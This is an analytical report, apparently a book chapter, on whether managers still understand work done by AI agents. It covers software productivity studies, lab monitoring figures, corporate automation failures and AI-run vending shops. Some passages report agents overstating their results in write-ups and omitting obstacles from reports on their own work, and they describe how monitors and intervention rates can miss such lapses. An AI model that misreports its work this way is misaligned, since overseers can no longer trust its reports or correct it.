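The company in the first study sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. It reached the target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of its pull requests.

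The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so staff do not seem to have split one change into three, although a target like this encourages it. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. AI probably did not cause all of the doubling. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

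After they started using AI, managers increased their output by about 86%, more than any other group, probably because AI helped people who had rarely written code to contribute. The number of pull requests doesn't show whether this brings managers closer to the work or leaves them responsible for code they can't explain.

Demirer and colleagues counted commits, which are sets of edits that a programmer saves together. Tools that complete code as the programmer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users receive. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps over the same period, but total use of new apps did not increase.

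The researchers explain the difference by the steps that people still perform, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally at one step and both start at 1, the output of that step is:

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

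If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. These figures use equal weights as an example, but other weights also produce a ceiling as long as human effort has a weight above zero.

None of these figures measures understanding. A slow human step may even be a good sign, since somebody may still be reading the code before it is released. But a company that compares 180% with 30% has an obvious reason to speed that step up, either by approving changes faster or by automating the review. The company that doubled its pull requests relied mostly on automation.

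### Who still reads the code

The number of pull requests at that company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. If the percentages apply to the same period, the number that no colleague reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, and the number that received a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. People at the company therefore discussed more code than before, but the amount that nobody discussed grew much faster.

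The company judged its progress by the number of merged pull requests, which showed the extra output but not the change in who read it. A manager who checked only whether that number was on target would have had no reason to ask who was reading the output.

Comments are an imperfect sign of attention. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, or comment only on a spelling mistake. Reviewers also did not neglect AI-written changes in particular. After adjusting for size, He and colleagues found that these changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge once human review began.

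By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines in the open-source AI projects had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. However, the share of these other changes that someone reviewed stayed close to 80%.

Comments per line fell more because changes became longer than because reviewers commented less, which makes the fall less alarming. Bodkin and colleagues' monthly totals imply that an average reviewed change without detected AI use received about 1.45 comments in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a fall of about a quarter. Over the same period, its average length grew from about 370 lines to 600. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely. Even so, reviewers probably have more to understand in each change than before, and they discuss it less.

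The similar decline in changes without detected AI use may mean AI wrote many of those too. The researchers traced AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end, but the true share is higher because some tools leave no trace.

Bodkin and colleagues separately examined 42 "fleet" accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. These accounts produced 4.7% of merged pull requests in early 2024 and 15.2% in the second quarter of 2026. People reviewed about half of the accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the reviewed share fell less, to around 40%. The researchers identified the accounts by volume alone and did not check whether they used AI, so some may belong to ordinary programs that make routine updates. Even so, a growing share of the work in these projects comes from accounts whose changes people seldom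 review.

### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

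Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of this research and development. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves, which does not require the person to understand the result.

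IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on these measures, adds that the share was below 1% in February. To calculate it, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and delegated part of the analysis to Claude. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated they were.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, because a person also supervises the tasks that Claude leads. But steering can range from explaining why a design will fail to typing "make it faster".

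Staff at the laboratories describe what these figures don't measure. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He also thinks researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models carry out. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, and added, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." That employee was failing the tests of explanation and correction while the company's output was growing fast.

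Such statements show that the problem occurs even among people who build AI for a living, but not how common it is, because Anthropic chose the quotations from internal discussions. Another employee in the same publication admires how much Claude achieved with minimal help.

People may also learn less from one another. An Anthropic employee recalled that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each favour created "a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster, but someone who asks Claude for help does not find out what a colleague is working on.

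*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff can't keep up simply by reading more. Many now spend time building tools to make the agents' work visible. Junior technical positions have also become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, as the economic model of Catalini and colleagues would predict. Hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise, although people may need some of that expertise to judge an agent's work well.

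### Do any of the metrics track understanding?

Bodkin and colleagues found no direct measure of how well people understand AI-run operations. The closest they found is how often people intervene, which both Anthropic and OpenAI report as a measure of their agents' performance. Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year.

The lower intervention rate could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them, and the rate alone cannot show which. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 20 sessions out of 100 and staff catch 15 of them. If staff later pay less attention and catch only 10, the intervention rate falls from 15% to 10% even though the agent is no better. Improved models probably explain much of the fall at Anthropic, since Claude also improved on outside tests.

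Anthropic's oversight measures are meant to find dangerous behaviour. According to IT之家, an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' actions in August. Another system picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer checking and passes the 50 most urgent to people. The approach is sensible for that purpose, but it is management by exception, so people learn very little about the ordinary work that makes up nearly everything the agents do.

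Outsiders have trouble finding out more. Anthropic gave METR unusually extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind them. A measure of staff understanding might be easier to publish, because a company could report how many teams could explain their work without revealing what the work was.

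### When agents report on their own work

People who no longer read the code often read an agent's summary instead. An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon said that staff had little choice but to have a second copy of the model read the first one's output, and that people had still been reading the code a model generation or so earlier. Managers depend on summaries even more than engineers do, because they see the work only after others have summarised it. If an agent also writes the engineer's report, the manager may be reading a summary that no person has compared with the work.

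AI agents' accounts of their own work can be too favourable. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that one model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and that both overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI had a human result for comparison, but a company that gives an agent a new problem usually has none, so it would have more trouble noticing the exaggeration.

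An agent can also behave better than its predecessor but give a less complete account of its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models were less likely than an earlier one to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the reader has no statement to check. If the furniture retailer's agent could not open the warehouse's stock records and used last week's copy instead, it might report only that it had scheduled every delivery. The report would be true, but the manager would not learn from it why some wardrobes were out of stock.

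OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Such instructions are easy to add, and other companies could presumably give similar ones to their own agents. But they do not eliminate omissions, so a manager still needs some evidence that does not come from the agent. The retailer could ask its agent to list the files it failed to open, then compare the list with the computer system's error log.

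### Can tests and automated review replace reading?

The quality figures are more reassuring. At the company that doubled its pull requests, people reviewed a smaller share of the code, but the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Both figures should have risen if laxer review had let many more faults through. Tests and automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch.

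Anthropic has more direct evidence that automated review works. It ran its automated reviewer over past changes to its code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs. However, the exercise does not show how well Claude finds mistakes in code that another copy of Claude wrote.

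Agents can also help correct faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and a little written information. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where people would normally have needed two or three days. Cases like this complicate the argument that companies must keep people able to repair every fault, because insisting on human repair would have prolonged the failure.

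Still, the revert figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because people undo a change only if they notice a problem with it. The share of pull requests that are reverts can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At the level of AI use the company had reached, reverts per developer were about 1.4 times as frequent as before, while all pull requests were 1.8 times as frequent. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but acknowledge that their figures miss defects, serious incidents and code that is hard to maintain. On maintainability, they cite an experiment by Borg and colleagues that found no disadvantage when other developers later extended code written with AI.

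Even perfect automated review would replace only part of what human review does. Programmers read one another's changes to find mistakes, but they also learn how the system works. If only an automated reviewer reads a change, it can find the mistakes, but the staff don't learn from the change. Stable revert rates may therefore mean that automated review catches mistakes about as well as people did, while the company's staff know less and less about the system. Staff could make up for this by asking an agent questions about the code, as some participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did, but the records do not show whether the company's staff did.

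A company can also undo a fault without anyone understanding it. LeadDev's *DORA metrics are lying to you and AI is making it worse* (2026) criticises popular software metrics for how often a team releases changes, how long they take, how often they fail and how quickly the team recovers. It includes the author's account of an outage that ended within minutes when engineers restored the previous version. The recovery time would have looked excellent, although nobody on the call could explain why the fix had worked.

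The article is one practitioner's opinion, and the writer does not blame AI for that outage. The writer thinks teams could always have healthy metrics and a system they could not explain, but that AI has made the problem much worse. The writer recommends asking how many people can describe a critical system from end to end, in plain language, in under five minutes. This is a rough test of explanation, but it takes little effort and would have added information that none of the three large studies recorded.

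Applying these results to other operations is an inference, also because software has advantages that those operations lack. Programmers can test a change in minutes and often restore the old version if it fails. The furniture retailer can restore its agent's old instructions just as quickly, but it cannot undo a delivery promise that a customer took a day off work for. If the retailer relied on automated checks as much as a software company does, it would probably discover more of its faults through complaints than the software company would.

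## Case reports: companies that automated decisions and service

Unlike the software records, which show automated work going fairly well, case reports mostly describe failures. The American stockbroker Knight Capital, the property website Zillow, the Swedish payments company Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia all automated decisions or customer service and later admitted a mistake or reached a settlement over one. Failures attract more attention than successes, so these cases don't show how common such mistakes are.

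The Knight and Zillow cases also predate AI agents built on language models. Knight's software followed fixed rules and Zillow's estimated prices from data, so applying either case to these agents is an inference.

| Company | What leaders watched | What this left out | Who noticed | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Shares building up in its accounts | Where they came from and what the limits were | Senior staff, when the market opened | About 45 minutes |
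| Zillow, 2021 | Homes bought, revenue, return per home | How prices would move before resale | Apparently Zillow itself | About two weeks from pausing offers to closing the business |
| Klarna, 2024 | Chats handled, speed, satisfaction, repeat enquiries | Possibly quality in harder cases | Unclear; the chief executive admitted it | About 15 months until the admission |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Calls saved by a voice bot | Growth in the total number of calls | Call-centre staff | About four weeks |

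### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August, one of its systems made trades that no customer had asked for. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, describes what happened that morning. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

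The system, called SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the system and did not test Power Peg again. Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm while the feature was switched off.

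In July 2012 Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, because Knight meant to delete that old feature at the same time. But a technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg.

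When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, customers' orders switched on Power Peg, which went on sending new orders after the original ones were complete. In all, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

No order had used Power Peg in nine years, so normal trading had given Knight no evidence about it. Knight's staff might have understood the everyday behaviour of SMARS very well and still known nothing about the part that failed.

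From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30, so there was time to investigate, but nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Anyone who did read them would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, which was probably not common knowledge nine years after Knight had stopped using it.

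As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Knight used this account partly for trades that its systems could not match to an order, and had given it a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring screen did not display limits, send alerts or stop the trading, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each had come from.

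Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too. The staff failed all three tests of understanding: they could not explain the positions, misjudged what removing the code would do, and made the fault worse when they tried to correct it.

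Missing safeguards explain the size of the loss at least as well as poor understanding does, and the SEC's case was about safeguards. If Knight had linked its trading to an automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure, the orders would have stopped early, even if nobody had known about Power Peg. The SEC also thinks that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. Knight could have ended the trading at any point by disconnecting SMARS, but it had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that. Such safeguards are valuable because they give people time to work out what has gone wrong.

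It is less clear that Knight had *lost* understanding, because the SEC did not establish who had originally understood Power Peg. But the SEC found that Knight could not describe its own systems accurately. A new rule required Knight to have a written description of its risk controls by July 2011. A year later, Knight was still adding a missing trading desk to the document, and reviewers had to spend a lot of time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls. Their first assessment had checked that existing controls worked as intended, but not what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

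Knight also learned little from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster exercise, one trading desk kept using test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The company responded with a narrow form of diagnostic control. It limited the hours of the system involved, changed one of that system's controls and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems might also send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for making only the changes needed to prevent the same problem from recurring.

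Knight agreed to pay a penalty of $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the new rule.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow publishes an estimated value, called the Zestimate, for most homes in the United States. In April 2018 its Zillow Offers business began buying homes directly from owners, renovating them and reselling them. Rich Barton, who returned as chief executive in February 2019, set a target of 5,000 homes a month.

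An owner who liked the Zestimate could ask Zillow for an offer. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate, and computer models then forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021 Zillow began to use the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets, without a pricing expert.

Much of what is publicly known about this process comes from investors who are suing Zillow, alleging that it misled them. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington set out their claims and let most of the case proceed. At that stage a court assumes the claims are true without testing them. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027, and Real Estate News (2026) reports that Zillow has asked the Supreme Court to hear its challenge to the class action.

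Before the collapse, several of Zillow's figures looked excellent. The company as a whole made a record profit of $52 million in the first quarter of 2021, which Fortune (2022) attributes partly to Zillow Offers. In the third quarter, revenue from the homes business was 534% higher than a year earlier.

That growth rate was flattering because the homes business had taken in only $187 million in the third quarter of 2020, compared with an average of about $612 million a quarter in the previous two (Zillow, 2021). Against that average, revenue had roughly doubled. Anyone who looked beyond the growth rate could also see that the homes business lost about $118 million before tax in the first half of 2021, while the company as a whole made a profit.

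Zillow wanted its return on each home to stay between −2% and +2%, but in the second quarter of 2021 it reached 5.76%. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, told investors that "a good chunk" of this came from rising house prices, though he thought some of the improvement would last. He could therefore explain at least part of the result, and his explanation implied that the return would shrink when price growth slowed. A return almost three times the top of the intended range was a good reason to question the success, as managers at *USA Today* would have done.

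Zillow bought more homes in the third quarter, acquiring 9,680 and selling only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In mid-October it stopped making new offers and blamed a labour shortage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get.

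Barton's explanation was that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that Zillow found prices too hard to forecast six months or more ahead, and that the business would have needed too much capital. By this account, Zillow knew how its process worked but overestimated how well anyone could predict the market.

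Zillow's published accuracy figures were not enough to show whether it would profit from the homes it bought. Its *Form 10-K* for 2021, an annual report to the SEC, gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes already on sale and 7.26% for other homes. On a $400,000 home, 7.26% is about $29,000, and half of the estimates for these other homes are off by a larger percentage. The figures also measure errors in estimating a home's current value, while Zillow's profit depended on the home's price several months later.

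A company can lose money buying houses with a pricing model that is right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose it offers $400,000 for each of two similar houses, but one has a leaking roof and is worth $380,000, while the other has a new kitchen and is worth $420,000. The offers are correct on average, but the first owner is likely to accept and the second will probably refuse, so the company overpays by $20,000 for the only house it buys. A pricing expert who knows what to ask about a house might catch some of these cases.

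The investors suing Zillow give a different explanation. They allege that its models underestimated how fast prices were rising, so its offers were too low and it missed its buying targets. They say Zillow responded by launching "Project Ketchup" and adding "overlays" that raised its offers well above what its algorithm and pricing analysts recommended. The average increase was between 4% and 8% from about June to August 2021.

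Shortly before the closure, Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. An overlay of 4% to 8% on a home at that price is $16,000 to $32,000. The Real Deal (2022) reports that Zillow lost an average of about $25,000 on every home it sold, before interest. That loss falls within the range, which is consistent with the allegation but doesn't prove it, partly because the two figures may cover different homes.

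Zillow seems to accept that it used some kind of overlay. According to an appeal ruling reproduced by the legal website FlawFinder, Zillow argued that it did not reveal its "manual overlays" until later in November 2021. The size and purpose of the overlays, and what Zillow told investors, are still in dispute.

If the investors are right, people at Zillow had lower, more accurate estimates, and managers overruled them to meet a target. Pressure to grow would then be the main cause, and more understanding would have helped only if the managers had been willing to act on it. The investors also claim that Zillow tried to save money by asking contractors to renovate more homes for less, until some refused the work and unfinished homes piled up. The labour shortage that Zillow blamed in October may therefore have been real but partly caused by Zillow itself.

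Zillow's later results support its account of its forecasting. The company had expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but lost $93 million on the 8,353 homes it sold, according to the technology site Input. The two figures may not cover exactly the same homes. But Barton told analysts in February 2022 that homes were selling faster and at better prices than Zillow had projected, according to the property news site RISMedia. Zillow had overestimated prices when it bought the homes and then underestimated them when it decided to leave the business. The second error is weaker evidence than the first, because companies have reasons to be cautious when they estimate losses.

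Poor forecasting and pressure to grow therefore explain Zillow's losses better than a loss of understanding does. Zillow did remove pricing experts, which fits the theory that automation takes away the people who would recognise a difficult case, but it had done so only in some markets and only a few months earlier. Nobody has published results comparing homes bought with and without an expert.

### Klarna

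Klarna, a buy-now-pay-later company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. According to the announcement, which FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries, and resolved their problems in under two minutes, compared with eleven before.

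Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected a gain of $40 million and changed its hiring as a result. It also mentioned that the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Klarna therefore had a reason to present the assistant as a success, although that does not make the figures false.

The announcement covers more than cost and speed, which should make surrogation less likely. But even several good measures can miss the same problem.

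Equal satisfaction scores are hard to interpret unless the assistant and the staff handled similar conversations. Suppose staff satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 70% of those with difficult ones. If the assistant takes all the simple questions and satisfies 70% of customers, its score equals that of the staff, who now answer only the difficult ones, but it is 20 points lower than the staff's score on simple questions. Klarna could test for this by randomly assigning similar enquiries to the assistant or a person and comparing the results.

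Repeat enquiries can fall because the assistant solves more problems or because customers give up. One month is too short to show whether dissatisfied customers eventually stop using Klarna.

In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost when organising its customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

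His admission is mainly about priorities. He could explain, at least in general terms, why quality had suffered, so this is not a clear case of a leader who could not explain his results. But he did so about fifteen months after Klarna had published figures that showed no decline. It is unclear who first noticed the lower quality, or whether managers knew which kinds of enquiry the assistant handled badly. Without that information, we cannot tell whether Klarna understood its service and chose to save money, or found out about the damage only when customers complained.

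Klarna kept using the assistant while bringing back people for some conversations. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the people who did the work publicly disputed the figure behind a decision to cut jobs. In June 2025 the bank introduced a voice bot on its customer enquiry line. The bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs.

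Commonwealth Bank said its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Employees told their union that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union took the bank to the workplace tribunal for not being open about the number of calls.

Both claims could have been true. If customers make 50,000 calls one week and 53,000 the next, and a new bot handles 2,000 of those, staff answer 51,000, which is 1,000 more than before. A manager who watches only the number of calls the bot handles will think the company needs fewer staff, when it needs slightly more.

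Even a real fall of 2,000 calls a week seems too small to justify the cuts. Divided among 45 employees, it comes to about 44 calls each, which would allow more than 50 minutes per call in a 38-hour week. Bots also tend to take the simple calls, and ITPro reports that the bank said it wanted to free its staff for more complicated matters. If each of the 2,000 calls had lasted five minutes, the bot would have saved the work of four or five people. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it did not explain them publicly.

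In August, after a three-week review, the bank reversed its decision. Staff could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave with a payment, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The bank apologised and told HRD that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). That explanation is vague, but the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months.

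The union had an interest in saving its members' jobs, so its account needs support from another source. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the *Australian Financial Review*, reports that the bank had to concede that calls had risen.

The decision-makers apparently failed the test of prediction, since they misjudged how many people the bank would need. Staff could tell that the phones were busy without seeing any of the bank's data, and they challenged the figures, as subordinates do under interactive control. The bank did not accept the challenge at first, so the staff had to take it to a tribunal.

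The bank could correct its mistake in about four weeks largely because the staff had not yet left. A year after the cuts, it might have had nobody who could explain why the figure was wrong. If AI agents answered every call, managers might also find extra demand harder to notice, since the agents would not work overtime or complain. That would be an advantage if the agents handled the extra calls well, but otherwise managers would need to learn of the problem from customers.

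One of the 45 employees, Kathryn Sullivan, had worked at the bank for 25 years and had spent the last few writing scripts for its chatbot, Bumblebee, and testing its answers. She had expected to move to another job when this work was finished, but the bank told her it no longer needed her. At the annual general meeting that year, she asked what the bank was doing to protect other staff, and pointed out that some people had been offered different jobs from the ones they had lost. The chairman replied, "We made a mistake," as Rose reports in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*.

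The bank may have paid her to write scripts, but her testing would also have taught her which questions the chatbot got wrong. A company that counts only the work an employee still has to do can easily overlook the value of this knowledge, which helps it recover from faults.

The mistake was far too small to show in the bank's overall results, which included a record profit of A$10.1 billion in the year to June 2025. A board that looked only at profit could not have learned that a call centre was short of people.

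The bank kept using AI for customer service after the reversal. In July 2026, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that the bank was extending an AI agent that connects customers to the right support. The bank is also expected to have cut about 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). The article does not separate the jobs lost to AI from those moved abroad or cut for other reasons.

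In November 2026 the heads of Australia's four largest banks were due to answer a parliamentary committee's questions about such cuts. The committee's chair, Ed Husic, wanted to know whether directors' insurance would cover boards that had adopted AI without thinking through the consequences.

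## Case reports: shops and a startup run through AI agents

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank used AI for part of their customer service. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI, puts agents in charge of whole small businesses. Andon Labs and its partners have published many of the agents' messages, so outsiders can compare a business's figures with the decisions behind them.

### An agent that managed another agent

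In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported that in the first phase Claudius lost money by handing out discounts and selling metal cubes for less than it paid.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item in stock had cost, compare suppliers' prices with a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before it bought anything. The shop expanded to New York and London, and money-losing weeks largely disappeared.

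Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Cash had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a common method in which a company sets a goal and the figures it will use to judge whether it has met it. For example, Cash could tell Claudius to sell 100 items in a week or to make no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a chat channel. This was diagnostic control of one agent by another. The agents also discussed strategy in the channel, so at least in form they did some of what Simons's managers did when debating their figures.

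### What 208% of target left out

One day Cash congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, or "208% of target". Revenue does not show what the goods cost. When Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss in the first phase, each sale raised revenue but reduced profit.

In the same message, Cash miscalculated how much more revenue the shop needed to reach its quarterly target. The shop had taken in $2,649.20 of a planned $15,000, which left $12,350.80, but Cash put the gap at $12,287.25. The error is only about $64, but nobody would find it by checking whether the day's revenue was on target.

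Anthropic wanted Cash to stop Claudius from giving so many discounts and free items. The table shows how the numbers of these and other concessions changed after Cash arrived. The costs are invented, based on the assumption that the average concession stayed the same size.

| Concession | Reported change in number | Weekly cost before (invented) | Weekly cost after (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% | $200 | $40 |
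| Free items | Halved | $100 | $50 |
| Refunds | Tripled | $100 | $300 |
| Store credits | Doubled | $100 | $200 |
| Total | | $500 | $590 |

In this example, discounts and free items, the two problems Cash was supposed to fix, cost the shop $210 less, but refunds and credits cost it $300 more. If D, F, R and C are the earlier costs of discounts, free items, refunds and credits, the total rises whenever 2R + C is greater than 0.8D + 0.5F. Anthropic did not publish the actual sums, but it notes that a discount reduces the shop's margin on an item, whereas a refund or credit gives up all the revenue.

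Cash approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, about eight times as many as it refused. Anyone who measured only discounts, or only counted the more than 100 refusals, would have thought Cash a strict manager.

Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to make money despite its chief executive. The published figures can't settle this because they are counts, not shares of sales. If sales tripled along with refunds, a sale was no more likely to end in a refund than before. Anthropic had also changed the models, tools and instructions along the way. Its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would probably have reduced discounts under any manager.

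Anthropic's researchers had read the agents' messages to each other, which gave them reason to doubt that the new chief executive deserved credit for the profits. A director who saw only the profit chart might have given it that credit and appointed one like it in every branch. Even the researchers were "not entirely sure why" the shop had sold its own branded hats so cheaply.

### Two agents with the same blind spots

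Anthropic thinks Cash and Claudius shared so many weaknesses because they ran on the same underlying model. It suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". When Claudius asked permission to be generous, the request went to its manager, Cash, which had the same inclination.

The two agents, which ran on the same model, also overlooked the same law. An Anthropic engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. If the onions cost more than that in January, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if they cost less, the customer would pay the shop. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A sales target could not have revealed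 this mistake.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses. One group of the machines had a chief-executive agent, and in months of operation Andon Labs never saw the agents below it try to overrule or sidestep its decisions. Disobedience therefore does not seem to have been the problem, but a chain of command like this passes on bad decisions as reliably as good ones.

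Cash and Claudius sometimes chatted all night, and their messages drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". Measured by message count, they were in very close contact, but they mostly praised each other. This supports the earlier inference that copies of one agent are poor critics of each other's work.

### Why procedures helped more than targets

Anthropic counts required procedures among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

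A procedure can give an agent the information it needs before it makes a decision, while a target is used to judge the decision afterward. Suppose a customer asks Claudius for a metal cube that costs the shop $100. Even with a target of no sales at a loss, Claudius may offer the cube for $60 because it doesn't know the cost. If it has to look up the supplier's price first, it can see that $60 is too low. Anthropic did not test procedures and targets separately, so its view of their relative effect is its own judgement.

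Anthropic compares procedures to institutional memory. Here the memory came from people who had seen Claudius quote prices without research and added a step to prevent it. A company that does not know how its agent makes mistakes would have trouble writing a useful procedure.

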